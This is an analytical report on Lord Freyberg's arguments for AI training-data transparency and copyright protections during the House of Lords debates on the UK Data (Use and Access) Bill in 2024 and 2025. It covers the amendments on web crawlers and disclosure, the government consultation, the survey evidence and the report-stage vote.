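# Lord Freyberg on AI training and copyright in the Data (Use and Access) Bill

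## Lord Freyberg, the data bill and copyright law in November 2024

Valerian Freyberg, the 3rd Baron Freyberg, is a British hereditary peer who sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, from 1994 to 2026. While Parliament debated the Data (Use and Access) Bill in 2024 and 2025, he argued that AI companies should have to disclose the copyright works they use to train their systems. The government's original bill covered many kinds of data, from bank transactions to maps of buried pipes, but did not address copyright. Freyberg was one of several peers who tried to add copyright provisions. He moved one amendment, on the definition of research, and co-signed three by Baroness Kidron on web crawlers, the programs that automatically visit web pages and copy their content.

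Freyberg came to the subject through the visual arts. He studied at Camberwell College of Arts and then the Slade School of Fine Art, and he is an artist member of the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), which manages copyright for visual artists. When he spoke on the bill, he declared his membership and thanked DACS for briefing him. DACS knows how artists earn their money, but it and its members also stand to gain from any rule that makes AI companies pay for images.

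Lord Freyberg was a crossbencher, a member of the Lords who belongs to no party. He was also an "excepted" hereditary peer: Parliament removed most hereditary peers in 1999 but let up to 92 stay, and his fellow hereditary peers elected him to one of those places. UK Parliament's *Lord Freyberg* dates the end of his membership to 29 April 2026, when a new Act removed the remaining hereditary peers. Some have since returned with life peerages, including the Earl of Clancarty and Viscount Colville of Culross, who both spoke about AI scraping while the bill was before the Lords. A House of Lords Library briefing updated in July 2026 lists no life peerage for Freyberg.

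### The bill and its stages

The government introduced the bill in the Lords on 23 October 2024. Wilkins (2025), in *The Data (Use and Access) Bill is introduced*, explains that it was essentially a revised version of the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which fell when the previous government called the 2024 general election. Ministers said the new bill would harness data for economic growth and modern digital government, and forecast £10 billion of benefit over ten years. Its eight parts would let customers share their data with other firms, set standards for digital identity services, give a map of underground pipes and cables a legal basis, move the registers of births and deaths towards electronic form, and change data protection law and its regulator. None of its 138 clauses dealt with copyright.

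A bill that starts in the Lords goes through several stages there before it reaches the elected House of Commons. At second reading, held on 19 November 2024 for this bill, members debate its main purposes and identify where they want changes. At committee stage, they debate it line by line. For this bill, that stage began on 3 December 2024 in Grand Committee, which meets away from the main chamber and holds no votes, so peers use amendments there mainly to get an explanation or a promise from a minister. Peers can vote changes into a bill at report stage, which began on 21 January 2025. After third reading, when peers tidy up the text, the bill goes to the Commons for the same stages. If the two Houses disagree, they send the bill back and forth until they agree on one text, a process known as ping-pong. This bill became law on 19 June 2025.

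The bill's omission of copyright drew complaints from the start. At second reading Kidron, who chairs the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation, asked, "why do we have a data Bill that is silent on data scraping?" (Scraping is the automated copying of web content.) She reminded ministers that Labour, when in opposition, had signed an amendment to the earlier bill that would have allowed scraping only if the site had opted in. The amendment would also have given legal force to robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that crawlers should avoid. Compliance with these files is currently voluntary. Labour, now in government, had brought back much of the earlier bill without the amendment.

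### Training, copying and Section 29A

Copyright gives the owner of a work, such as a book, a photograph or a song, the right to authorise or forbid certain acts, including copying. Training a generative AI model normally involves copying, because a developer must first collect the material from which the model will learn. For an image generator, that material can include billions of pictures with descriptive keywords attached. Software analyses them for patterns and associations, which the finished model uses to produce new pictures. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the consultation paper that the UK government published a month after the bill's second reading, states that copying works to train a model requires a licence unless an exception applies.

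That sentence involves two disputes. The first is over whether existing exceptions already cover training. Some developers argue that they do, citing for example the exception for temporary copies made during a technological process, such as those in a browser's cache. Rights holders disagree. The EU introduced the temporary-copies exception in 2001, when generative AI was far less developed, and the government said it was unclear whether it applies to training. The second dispute is over where the copying happens, because that determines which country's copyright law applies. The government acknowledged in the same paper that leading developers do not train their models in the UK. A British illustrator may therefore be right that UK law requires her permission and still have no claim under it, because a company copied her pictures in another country. This gap limits how much restating UK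 copyright law can help her, and Kidron's amendments were partly an attempt to close it.

The exception that bears most directly on AI is Section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* (1988), which Parliament added in 2014. It covers text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material. A person may copy a work without permission in order to analyse it by computer, on three main conditions:

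- the person already has lawful access to the work, for instance through a library subscription;
- the analysis is for the sole purpose of non-commercial research;
- the copy carries a sufficient acknowledgement.

Section 29A covers non-commercial research, so a university linguist can use it to count word frequencies in ten thousand novels, but a company building a chatbot to sell cannot. According to the University of Sheffield's guidance for researchers, *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, the exception excludes any purpose that is directly or indirectly profit-making, and researchers may not pass on the copies they make.

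In 2022 the previous, Conservative government decided to remove the non-commercial limit. *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception*, published on the Kluwer Copyright Blog that August, described the government's plan for an exception that would allow mining for any purpose. Artists would have had no way to refuse. EU law also permits commercial mining but lets rights holders opt out, a difference the law firm Linklaters pointed out in *UK Government announces new copyright exception for commercial text and data mining*.

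Ministers dropped the plan within about a year, and accounts of the reason differ. Reed Smith's *UK government launches consultation on AI and copyright* attributes the retreat to intense lobbying from the creative industries. Freyberg told the Lords in December 2024, in a speech reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024), that the government had concluded it had decided on the plan without appropriate evidence. Both may be true, since lobbying can show a government that its evidence is thin. The law did not change, and in November 2024 the UK had no exception written for commercial training on unlicensed works.

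### The speech of 19 November 2024

Freyberg's second reading speech, which the website Parallel Parliament reprints from the official record in *Lord Freyberg debates involving the Department for Business and Trade* (2024), covered the whole bill. He mainly complained that AI had advanced quickly since the earlier bill while the government was loosening the rules on data. On copyright, he relied on evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He said the evidence documented systematic unauthorised use of copyright works, harvested across the internet in ways that bypassed licensing.

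The government has since conceded most of the facts in this claim. In its December paper, it said that developers in many cases train on works from the public internet without an express licence, that the creators receive no compensation, and that creators often cannot tell whether a dataset includes their work. Whether the use was unlawful remained in dispute, and for the reasons above, that depends heavily on where a company made its copies.

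Freyberg then said that the creative industries contribute £126 billion a year to the economy and "stand particularly exposed". Kidron gave the origin of the figure in the same debate, also reprinted by Parallel Parliament (2024). It is an estimate of gross value added in 2022, meaning the value of what a sector produces minus the cost of what it buys in, and it came with a figure of 2.4 million jobs. The government used £124.8 billion a month later, so the size of the sector is not in doubt. But the £126 billion covers the whole sector, including advertising and video games, and does not measure how much of that income AI puts at risk. It therefore supports little more than the argument that the sector is too large to treat carelessly.

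He was more specific about visual artists, saying that many photographers, illustrators and designers already earned far below the minimum wage and that AI was now eroding their commission rates and licensing revenues. He called these effects "documented" but gave no survey or figure for them in the November speech. The claim is plausible for people who sell individual images to clients who can now generate a substitute, but he did not support it with survey results, from DACS, until committee stage.

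The harm he described most vividly was imitation. He told the House that AI systems can "instantaneously generate derivative works that mimic their distinctive styles and techniques", without attribution or payment. This conflates imitating a style with copying a work. Copyright protects works and the creative expression in them, but not style. A model's output may infringe if it contains a substantial part of a particular painting, but a painter has no copyright claim over a new picture in her style that contains no substantial part of any one of her paintings, just as she would have none against a person who learned to paint like her.

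Her possible claim concerns the copies that the company made for training, and it does not depend on what the model later produces. It is also the only way copyright lets her limit imitation, because she can refuse or charge a company that needs her permission to copy her work. The concern about style therefore indirectly supports a licensing requirement. It does not show that a model's pictures break the law, and a duty to disclose training data would give an artist no remedy against imitation as such.

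Freyberg also said the bill weakened existing protections. "Most alarmingly", he said, it removed transparency requirements for organisations that used personal data, including data about individual creators, for research, archives or statistics. These requirements come from data protection law, which covers details such as a photographer's name and biography but not the copyright in her photographs. Freyberg overstated the change. Under the rules then in force, an organisation that had collected someone's data for one purpose had to tell that person before reusing it for another. According to the UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2024), clause 77 lifted this duty for research, archiving and statistics only where informing people would take disproportionate effort, and the organisation still had to protect people's interests, for example by publishing the information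 instead.

The change was even smaller for scraped data. A company that takes an artist's details from a website has obtained them indirectly, and the law already excused organisations from giving notice about such data where doing so was impossible or took disproportionate effort. The departments behind the bill wrote these notes and had an interest in making the change look modest, but their account of the clause is detailed and Freyberg offered no other reading of it.

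His related argument about clause 67 was stronger. For data protection purposes, the clause defined scientific research to include commercial work that could reasonably be described as scientific. Freyberg called this a loophole for profit-driven companies. It was unclear whether training a commercial model would meet the definition, and this question led him to move his amendment in committee.

In November he wanted a system in which creators and news publishers could "meaningfully authorise and license their works for a fair fee". The only transparency he discussed was that owed to people about their personal data. A month later he argued that developers should have to disclose their training material, which became his main demand.

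Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister in charge of the bill, had just named Freyberg in her closing speech when Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, from her own party, interrupted. He asked whether people whose work companies had scraped would simply have to go to court. Jones answered that the government was working on an approach and would announce details in due course. Stevenson pressed her again, saying that AI companies were "not paying for it but just taking it". Kidron added that rights holders had no way to find out that their work had been scraped, and Jones offered to write to both peers.

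### The consultation of 17 December 2024

The government published the details four weeks later, between two sittings of the committee, in a consultation paper that set out four options. It could leave the law alone. It could require an express licence in every case, including for models trained abroad if their makers offered services in the UK, which was close to what Freyberg and Kidron wanted. It could create a broad exception with few or no restrictions, as Singapore has. Or it could allow commercial training on any work to which a developer had lawful access, including anything on the open web, unless the rights holder had expressly reserved their rights. The government preferred the last option. It feared that a licence-only rule would drive AI development to the EU and the United States, and might not increase licensing.

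The government called its preferred mechanism "rights reservation", while critics called it an opt-out. Existing law requires a company to get permission before it copies an artist's work, but the mechanism would let the company copy the work unless the artist opted out.

How much artists would lose from this depends on how easily they could refuse, and the government acknowledged the difficulties. The most widely used tool, robots.txt, applies to a whole website. It cannot mark a single picture or let an owner allow search engines while refusing AI training. A reservation on one copy of a work also doesn't protect copies that lack it, a serious weakness for an illustrator whose pictures circulate on clients' pages and social media. The government proposed to develop better technical standards first and introduce the exception only once they worked.

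The government's second condition was that developers be more open about what they trained on, and it promised not to introduce a copyright exception without "robust" measures to ensure this. It suggested that these might include disclosing specific works and datasets, identifying web crawlers and their purposes, and keeping records, though it also raised concerns about the burden on small firms and the need to protect trade secrets. Ministers and Freyberg were closer on the need for disclosure than the tone of the later debates suggests, but the government offered transparency as part of a package with an exception, while Freyberg wanted it as a means of enforcing existing law. The consultation was due to close on 25 February 2025, five weeks after report stage began, so peers would have to vote on disclosure before the government had received all the responses.

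## Committee stage, December 2024: the research definition and three clauses on web crawlers

### Amendment 60

Freyberg moved his own amendment, amendment 60, on 10 December 2024, the second day of committee stage. It concerned clause 67, the new definition of scientific research in data protection law. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes, in *Data Use and Access Bill data sharing and data protection*, recalled that worries about this definition opened the day's debate. The clause covered "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", and added "whether publicly or privately funded" and "whether carried out as a commercial or non-commercial activity". Freyberg's amendment would have kept the first phrase and cut the other two.

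Freyberg was worried that the definition could affect copyright. Section 29A allows text and data mining only for non-commercial research. If Parliament declared in one Act that commercial work counts as scientific research, a company might try the same argument under another. The explanatory statement in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Second Marshalled List of Amendments* gives this as the reason for the change. Freyberg called it a probing amendment, meaning he wanted an assurance rather than a vote. In the speech that Parallel Parliament reprints, he offered to withdraw it if the minister confirmed that the definition had no effect on copyright law. If it did, he wanted her to propose her own amendment to protect the 1988 Act, so that the bill did not settle the question before the government had consulted anyone.

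The legal risk was small because clause 67 defined scientific research only for the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main body of rules on personal data. Section 29A does not refer to the GDPR or use the phrase "scientific research". It has its own test of non-commercial purpose, which a broader definition in data protection law would not change.

It is also unclear whether the amendment would have kept commercial research out of the definition. Cutting the two phrases would have left a definition that did not mention money, and the GDPR already advised a broad reading that included privately funded work. Amendment 61, from the Conservative Viscount Camrose, would have excluded commercial research more directly, by limiting the definition to research "carried out only as a non-commercial activity". His colleague Lord Lucas thought any such line was indefensible. He said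 he had just heard evidence from engineering biologists, all of whom were doing science and hoped to make money from it.

Baroness Jones gave Freyberg the assurance he sought, saying that "changes to the data protection framework do not change copyright law", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Grand Committee debates in the Lords on 10th Dec 2024* (2024). He withdrew the amendment. The exchange was still useful because courts can sometimes use a minister's clear statement to interpret an ambiguous Act.

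Her assurance left open how the definition would apply to personal data. Holmes had asked whether a language model whose makers had scraped much of their data would qualify as scientific research if it reached medically significant conclusions. Jones said that such questions were best assessed case by case, with guidance from the data protection regulator, and that a company would still need a lawful basis for using anyone's personal data. She also said that research that did not count as scientific under the existing rules would not count under the bill.

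### Three duties and one illustrator's website

The committee reached web crawlers on 18 December, the day after the government published its consultation. Kidron moved Amendment 204 and also spoke to 205 and 206. Freyberg had signed all three, as had Lord Stevenson and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, a former intellectual property lawyer. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Fourth Marshalled List of Amendments* shows that each would have required the Secretary of State to write regulations, rather than placing a duty directly on companies. The Secretary of State would have had to lay a draft before Parliament within six months of the bill becoming law, and both Houses would then have had to approve it.

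Consider how the three would have worked for an illustrator who shows two hundred pictures on her own website. Her server keeps a log of the crawlers that visit, but a crawler's name may tell her nothing about who sent it or why. Amendment 205 would have required its operator to publish:

- the crawler's name and the legal entity responsible for it;
- each purpose for which the operator uses it;
- the companies that receive the data it collects;
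- a single point of contact for copyright holders' questions and complaints.

She could then look up an unfamiliar name and learn, for example, that a data supplier had copied her portfolio and passed it to two AI developers. Kidron thought disclosing the recipients was crucial, because a developer that buys scraped material from a supplier can otherwise go unidentified.

Amendment 205 would also have required separate crawlers for search, for training and for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up documents while it answers a question. Website owners use robots.txt to give instructions to each crawler by name, so if one crawler serves both search and AI, the illustrator cannot refuse AI use without losing the search engine that brings her clients. Some companies had begun to separate the two. Since 2023 Google had let website owners opt out of training for its Gemini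 models, but its ordinary search crawler also supplied the AI summaries in its results. The amendment would have forbidden operators to make her work harder to find in a search engine because she had excluded a crawler.

That last rule was drafted too broadly. It applied when a site excluded any crawler, including the one that builds the search index, and a search engine would struggle to list pages it wasn't allowed to visit. The Earl of Effingham, speaking for the Conservative opposition, said he did not see how the rule could work unless the law also required continued use of indexing crawlers. Limiting the rule to AI crawlers would have solved the problem.

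Amendment 206 would have required crawler operators to disclose the web addresses they had visited, information identifying individual works, the type of data collected and the period of collection. They would have had to update this every month and give copyright holders access on request. The illustrator could have asked a company about her site and received, say, a list of 140 image files it had copied in March. Effingham wondered how this would work for models whose crawlers visit billions of documents, and how a copyright holder would know which company to ask. The disclosures under Amendment 205 would have partly answered his second question for crawlers that visited the illustrator's own site, but she would have had to guess which companies had copied her pictures from clients' pages.

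Freyberg described Amendment 206 as giving artists a record of "what works were used in the training process". Its wording covered only works that an operator's own crawlers had scraped. A company may scrape a picture without training on it, or train on one it downloaded in a collection that somebody else assembled. Clement-Jones gave an example of the second case in the same debate: Books3, a dataset of pirated books in which the *Financial Times* had found more than 85 titles by 33 members of the House of Lords. A developer that downloaded Books3 without using a crawler could have argued that it had nothing to disclose.

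Under Amendment 204, regulations would have set out what UK copyright law requires of companies that run web crawlers or general-purpose AI models. They would have applied to any operator that marketed its products in the UK, and to every stage of a model's life: pre-training (the first and largest round of learning), fine-tuning (later training that adapts a model to particular tasks) and retrieval. Under these rules, if a company had copied the illustrator's work in March, she would know whom to write to and which official rules to cite.

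If the company ignored her letter, she would still have to sue. Lord Faulks, who chaired the press regulator IPSO and supported the amendments, asked how people would get a remedy when litigation was so expensive. Clement-Jones conceded that the amendments contained no enforcement mechanism. He wanted an expert regulator that could impose large fines.

### Payment and the DACS survey

This gap was awkward because Freyberg had based much of his case on the cost of going to court. He said individual artists "simply cannot access judicial redress", which slightly overstates the problem, since England has a small claims procedure for copyright disputes worth up to £10,000, designed for people without lawyers. It suits a photographer whose picture appears in a company's brochure far better than an illustrator with a novel claim against a foreign AI developer. The illustrator would face the difficulty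 Freyberg described. Disclosure would have made it cheaper for her to find out what had happened, and a group of artists or a body such as DACS could have used the same records to negotiate for many people at once.

Freyberg had negotiation in mind when he told the committee that Amendment 204 would clarify that AI companies owed artists remuneration at every stage of development. The amendment mentioned neither payment nor licences, although Kidron described it as requiring a licence or express permission. Its connection to payment was indirect. If copyright law requires permission, an artist can charge for it, give it for free or refuse. The regulations might have spelled this out, but the amendment left their content to a minister whose preferred policy was to let companies copy work unless the artist objected.

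Freyberg argued that artists would accept a licensing system, saying that 84% of respondents to a DACS survey would join one. Selhi (2024), writing as DACS's head of policy in *AI and Artists*, says the survey took place at the end of 2023 and had 1,000 respondents, of whom 352 added comments. DACS announced the results on 18 January 2024 in *New survey shows 89% of UK artists want the Government to better...* (2024).

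The sample was self-selected. DACS sent out an online form through its mailing list and social media, according to DJS Research's *Almost nine in ten artists want the UK government to bring in...*. About 94% of those who answered were artists, and the rest were representatives and beneficiaries. The Independent's *Visual artists need better protection from AI, group warns* reported that the poll went to all 180,000 of DACS's artist members worldwide. Fewer than one in a hundred replied, and people already worried about AI had the most reason to reply.

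DACS reported that the 84% would sign up for a licensing mechanism that paid them when AI used their work. Selhi described them as favouring a scheme that would pay a royalty for training. Freyberg added the words "with their consent", which fits a separate finding that 95% wanted to be asked first. Neither of the society's summaries mentions a price, and few people turn down money when no drawback is mentioned. The figure is good evidence for Freyberg's modest point that these artists did not reject AI in principle, but it doesn't show that they would accept what a developer would be willing to pay. DACS also had a direct interest in the answer, since Selhi presented a licensing mechanism run by the society as a step towards fair payment.

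A larger survey of writers gave a similar result. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, the writers' counterpart to DACS, heard from 13,574 members, and about 81% said they would welcome collective licensing, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*. About 77% did not know whether anyone had used their work to train AI. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024) surveyed 459 artists about the tension between AI's usefulness to them and its threat to their work, and described their views as nuanced.

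Freyberg also argued for licensing on commercial grounds, saying that the risk of being sued over unlicensed training deters investment, especially in small firms that cannot afford a court case. DACS members had told the society that some clients were asking artists not to use AI products for fear of liability. The risk is real, but any clear rule would reduce it, including the broad exception that Freyberg opposed. A licence requirement would give firms certainty while preserving the artist's claim, but a developer could also escape the risk by training in another country.

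### The list of 16,000 names

Freyberg's main example of why artists need disclosure was a US lawsuit against Midjourney, which makes an image generator. He said the case "was initiated only after a leak" had revealed the names of more than 16,000 artists whose work the company had allegedly used. This does not match the dates. Three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, filed the first complaint against Midjourney and two other companies in January 2023. Their lawyers attached a list of artists' names to an amended complaint that November, and the 16,000-name version attracted wide attention around the start of 2024.

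The artists had begun with "Have I Been Trained?", a search tool made by the company Spawning that lets people check whether their pictures appear in large training datasets. Freyberg said it gave "only surface-level information" because it could not show artists which companies had used their work, or how. In October 2023 the judge allowed Andersen's main copyright claim against Stability AI, another of the defendants, to go ahead, relying partly on her search results from the site. He dismissed the claims against Midjourney but let the artists amend them, telling them to clarify whether they were accusing the company of training on their pictures itself or of using Stability's model.

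The history of the case therefore supports his argument better than his own version did. No search tool can examine a dataset that a company keeps private. The tool helped the artists against Stability because the dataset was public and Stability had acknowledged using it. Midjourney had disclosed much less, and the artists struggled to say exactly what it had done.

### Opt-outs

Freyberg ended his speech by criticising the consultation, which he called "an incredibly unfair trade-off". He objected that nobody had built a workable opt-out system for AI, and that ministers alone would decide when one was good enough. He also argued that artists cannot control copies of their work once other people share them. Visual artists have to display their pictures to earn a living, so they cannot protect their work by keeping it offline.

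Effingham, from the opposition, also warned that crawlers could ignore robots.txt or pick up a work from someone else's copy. Clement-Jones added that developers often scrape a site before they announce a model, so an owner who opts out after the announcement is too late, because a work cannot be deleted from a model once it has been used in training.

Freyberg's evidence from Europe was weaker. He said that opt-outs had failed there, forcing the EU to add transparency rules in its AI Act. Those rules suggest that an opt-out needs disclosure to support it, but they do not show that an opt-out with disclosure, which the British government was proposing, would also fail.

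His own side's Amendment 205 would also have made opting out easier, by having crawlers named so that the illustrator could block them one at a time. This was largely consistent with Freyberg's defence of existing law, under which a company would need her permission whether or not she had blocked its crawler. Under the government's plan, a missed crawler or an unmarked copy would count as permission. Selhi drew the same distinction when she wrote that opt-out tools could not replace licensing but that companies should respect them.

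### Whether the law was clear

Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied for the government that the existing situation was "clearly not working" and could lead to many long court cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Grand Committee debates in the Lords on 18th Dec 2024* (2024). He did not argue against the three amendments in detail. He said that the consultation covered their subjects and that any solution had to be easy for artists to use. When Kidron asked whether he accepted that companies were committing theft, he answered that "it is unclear what the rights are and how they are being protected". She withdrew Amendment 204, and nobody moved the other two.

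Freyberg had already rejected that answer in his speech. He called the idea that copyright law lacked clarity "completely untrue" and said tech lobbyists were promoting it. Yet a few minutes earlier he had told the committee that Amendment 204 would "settle ongoing arguments" about whether UK law applies when a company trains its model abroad, which implies that the law was not completely clear.

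The High Court considered the question a year later, in a case that Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had brought against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. It still argued that the model was itself an infringing copy, which Stability had imported into the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because it did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point to the Court of Appeal.

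The judgment did not decide whether a company may train on unlicensed works inside the UK. Freyberg's position was strong on that question, since the government said that such copying needs a licence unless an exception applies. The judgment favoured the companies on training abroad, which is how the leading developers work. An illustrator whose pictures Stability had copied on an American server could not have used UK copyright law against either the training or the finished model.

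Amendment 204 probably would not have helped her. It would have applied to Stability because the company offered its product in the UK, but the regulations could only have clarified the steps needed to comply with UK copyright law. If that law does not restrict copying in another country, a company could have replied that it had no steps to take. To close the gap, Parliament would have had to state that a model sold in the UK must meet UK copyright standards wherever its maker trained it.

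## Report stage, January 2025: disclosure and trade secrets

Kidron brought a revised package of amendments to report stage on 28 January 2025. Amendment 61 would have made ministers write regulations requiring AI companies to comply with UK copyright law "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which they copied the works. It covered web crawlers and general-purpose AI models with links to the UK, a test taken from the Online Safety Act 2023, under which a service qualifies if it has a significant number of UK users or targets the UK market. The companies behind them would have had to comply even if, for example, they copied a British illustrator's pictures on an American server.

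Freyberg again signed the amendments, which are printed in the House of Lords' *Second Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2025). Amendment 62, on the identity of crawlers, repeated most of the committee version, including the rule on search results that the Earl of Effingham had thought unworkable. Amendment 63 kept the monthly updates and access on request but covered much more material. The committee version applied only to works scraped by an operator's own crawlers. The new version would have required developers to disclose all the text and data they used for training, including downloaded collections such as the pirated Books3, as well as where the material came from and how they obtained it.

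### From request to remedy

The largest addition was enforcement, which Lord Clement-Jones had admitted in committee was missing. Amendment 64 would have made the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, responsible for it. The Commissioner could have demanded information from a company, inspected its compliance, ordered it to act and fined it. The maximum fine would have matched that for the most serious breaches of data protection law, which is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers would have extended to companies based abroad. Amendment 44A would have required the Commissioner to report on how well the office was enforcing the rules.

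Suppose the illustrator finds an unfamiliar crawler in her website's log. She looks up its operator and asks the published contact which of her pictures the company has used. If the company refuses to answer, she can ask the Commissioner to investigate. She can also sue it for failing to disclose, seeking damages for any loss and a court order requiring it to answer. Once she has the records, she can offer the company a licence or sue it for copyright infringement.

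Amendment 64 applied only to the disclosure duties in Amendments 62 and 63. The Commissioner could have fined a company for hiding what it copied, but could not have ruled that the copying was unlawful or made the company pay the copyright owner. For that, she would still have had to go to court and face the costs Freyberg had described in December. Her right to sue over non-disclosure would have helped mainly by forcing the company to answer, because it is hard to show how much money someone has lost by not being told what was copied.

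It was also debatable whether the Commissioner was the right regulator. Kidron's *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, given as written evidence to MPs after the vote, argued that the office had already studied scraping as a data protection problem and that companies would find one regulator simpler than two. But expertise in personal data does not imply expertise in copyright. Clement-Jones, who had signed the amendment, told the House earlier on the afternoon of the debate that the office had "a poor record on enforcement" and was reluctant to issue fines.

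### Confidential access for artists' representatives

Freyberg's speech, in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)*, was much shorter than his committee speech and dealt only with transparency. He said that one of the biggest obstacles to fair pay was that AI companies did not reveal which works they had trained on. The companies resisted disclosure on the grounds that it would expose trade secrets. "While I understand that business need", he said, "it cannot come at the expense of creators." He proposed letting creators' representatives see, "on a confidential basis", how companies had used the works, so that the two sides could agree licences.

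This was a concession by Freyberg, who in committee had wanted companies to give their records to rights holders on request and had not discussed trade secrets. Kidron conceded less in her evidence to MPs, where she quoted a warning from a trade association for the largest technology firms that transparency rules could expose trade secrets and endanger the security of models. She replied that a company's valuable secrets lay in how it curated and weighted its data, and that copyright holders would learn only whether it had used their own work.

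Her reply works only if the law limits each answer in that way. A company that tells an illustrator it used 140 of her pictures reveals almost nothing about a dataset of billions, but a complete list of the works it chose would show a competitor much about how it curates data. Amendment 63 required the information to be "accessible to copyright owners upon request" and left the details to regulations, without limiting owners to information about their own works. A rival AI developer can also own copyrights. Freyberg's proposal would have reduced this risk by controlling who saw the list.

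A collecting society such as DACS could have made good use of such access. These societies often sell blanket licences, each covering a large number of works. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) said in its response to the government's consultation that it sells such licences where individual deals are impractical. The CLA passes revenue to its four members, one of which is DACS, and they pay authors, publishers and visual artists.

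If a developer gave DACS a confidential list of image files, DACS could check it against its members' work and find, say, 40,000 pictures by 3,000 artists. It could use those numbers to negotiate a price and then to divide the money. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* of March 2026, developers objected that they often cannot identify the owners of individual works, because there is no reliable register or metadata. A society that knows its members' pictures could identify some of those owners for them.

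If the confidentiality terms stopped DACS from passing on details, the illustrator could be paid without finding out which company had copied which picture, so she could not decide to refuse that company or sue it. Freyberg described the access as a means to licensing and did not say whether representatives could also use it to bring claims, which matters to an artist who wants to keep her work out of AI altogether.

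An illustrator who belonged to no collecting society would have had nobody to look for her pictures. She would have had to join one to find out whether they had been used, and DACS would have gained a privileged position in the market. Amendment 63 would have served her better because it gave every copyright owner access. Freyberg did not say whether confidential access should add to that right or replace it, but his continued support for the amendment suggests he wanted both. The two could have worked together, with DACS negotiating from the full list while individual artists asked about their own pictures.

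His comparison with data rights also supports direct access. He said that these rights had given millions of people the power to know when their data had been used. Under data protection law, a person can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about her without going through a representative. Some respondents to the government's consultation proposed a similar right for copyright. Companies would publish a general list of their sources, and a rights holder checking for a specific breach could request details about individual works.

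### The EU's training-data summary

The EU protects trade secrets by asking for less detail. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models there to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires each company to describe its crawlers and when they collected material, name the large public datasets it used, and list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized firms can list the top 5% or the top 1,000 domains instead.

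Companies do not have to list individual works, and they can give the size of their training data in very broad ranges. They have to disclose little about datasets that rights holders licensed to them commercially, because those rights holders already know about the deal. They have to name other private datasets obtained from third parties only if the existence of those datasets is already public.

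The summary would probably not help the illustrator. Her website, with two hundred pictures, is unlikely to be in any company's top 10% of domains. The list might include a large portfolio site where she also shows her work, but she could not tell from it whether the company had copied her pages. The Commission recommends that companies answer rights holders who ask about an unlisted domain, but does not require it. DACS could use the summaries to decide which companies to approach, but not to count its members' pictures in the training data.

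The summaries have also been slow to appear. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office had no power to enforce it until a year later, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many of them had released updated models since the template came out. The search covers only the period before enforcement, so it cannot show whether the threat of a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, has since changed the companies' behaviour. It does suggest that Kidron was right to put penalties in her package, since major companies had not published even this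 modest summary before the AI Office could fine them.

### Lord Vallance's answer

Freyberg ended his speech by asking the minister, Lord Vallance, to confirm that the transparency measures in the consultation would not be "conditional on a reservation rights system", meaning an opt-out. In the consultation paper, the UK government had called greater transparency a "prerequisite" for its preferred opt-out approach. Artists who opposed that approach could reasonably fear that if ministers dropped it, they would drop the disclosure rules too.

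Disclosure does not require an opt-out. Just before Freyberg spoke, Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee that had studied large language models, told peers that the amendments would work with either an opt-in or an opt-out.

Vallance said he agreed "wholeheartedly" with Freyberg and others about the importance of transparency, and called it a key objective of the consultation. Freyberg had asked him to confirm that the government would require disclosure if it abandoned the opt-out, but Vallance did not say whether it would. The government was clearer in its 2026 report, where it said that transparency measures would also form part of the option to strengthen copyright by requiring licences.

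Vallance opposed the amendments mainly because he thought it "premature" to choose specific solutions before the consultation closed. He also said they did not account for training data that developers get from sources other than web crawling. This was a fair criticism of the committee version, but Amendment 63 now covered those sources. His concern about small businesses was stronger, because the amendments, unlike the EU's template, had no lighter rules for them.

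His most serious warning was that if the UK adopted the world's strictest copyright rules, companies would still train on British works elsewhere, and their models "would no longer be available here". This was an argument against Amendment 61 but not against a duty to disclose, which a company could meet without changing where or how it trained. Kidron later dismissed the warning as a threat that technology firms had often made without foundation, and pointed out that the Online Safety Act already regulates foreign services with British users. Neither gave evidence of how many companies would leave, which would probably depend on whether the UK required them to disclose their training data or to license all of it.

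### The vote and the smart fund

Kidron told the House that she expected to lose, but peers passed Amendment 44A by 145 votes to 126. By itself, the amendment only added a subject to the Commissioner's reports, but the vote decided the whole package, so the linked clauses went into the bill too. UK Parliament's division record lists Freyberg among the 49 crossbenchers who voted for the amendment, alongside 54 Liberal Democrats, 22 Conservatives and four Labour peers.

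No Conservative voted against the amendment, although the party's spokesman, Viscount Camrose, had declined to support it and wanted to wait for the consultation. Almost all the opposing votes came from Labour. Kidron's victory therefore depended on most Conservatives not voting, as well as on support from across the House. The Commons, where the government had a large majority, later removed the clauses.

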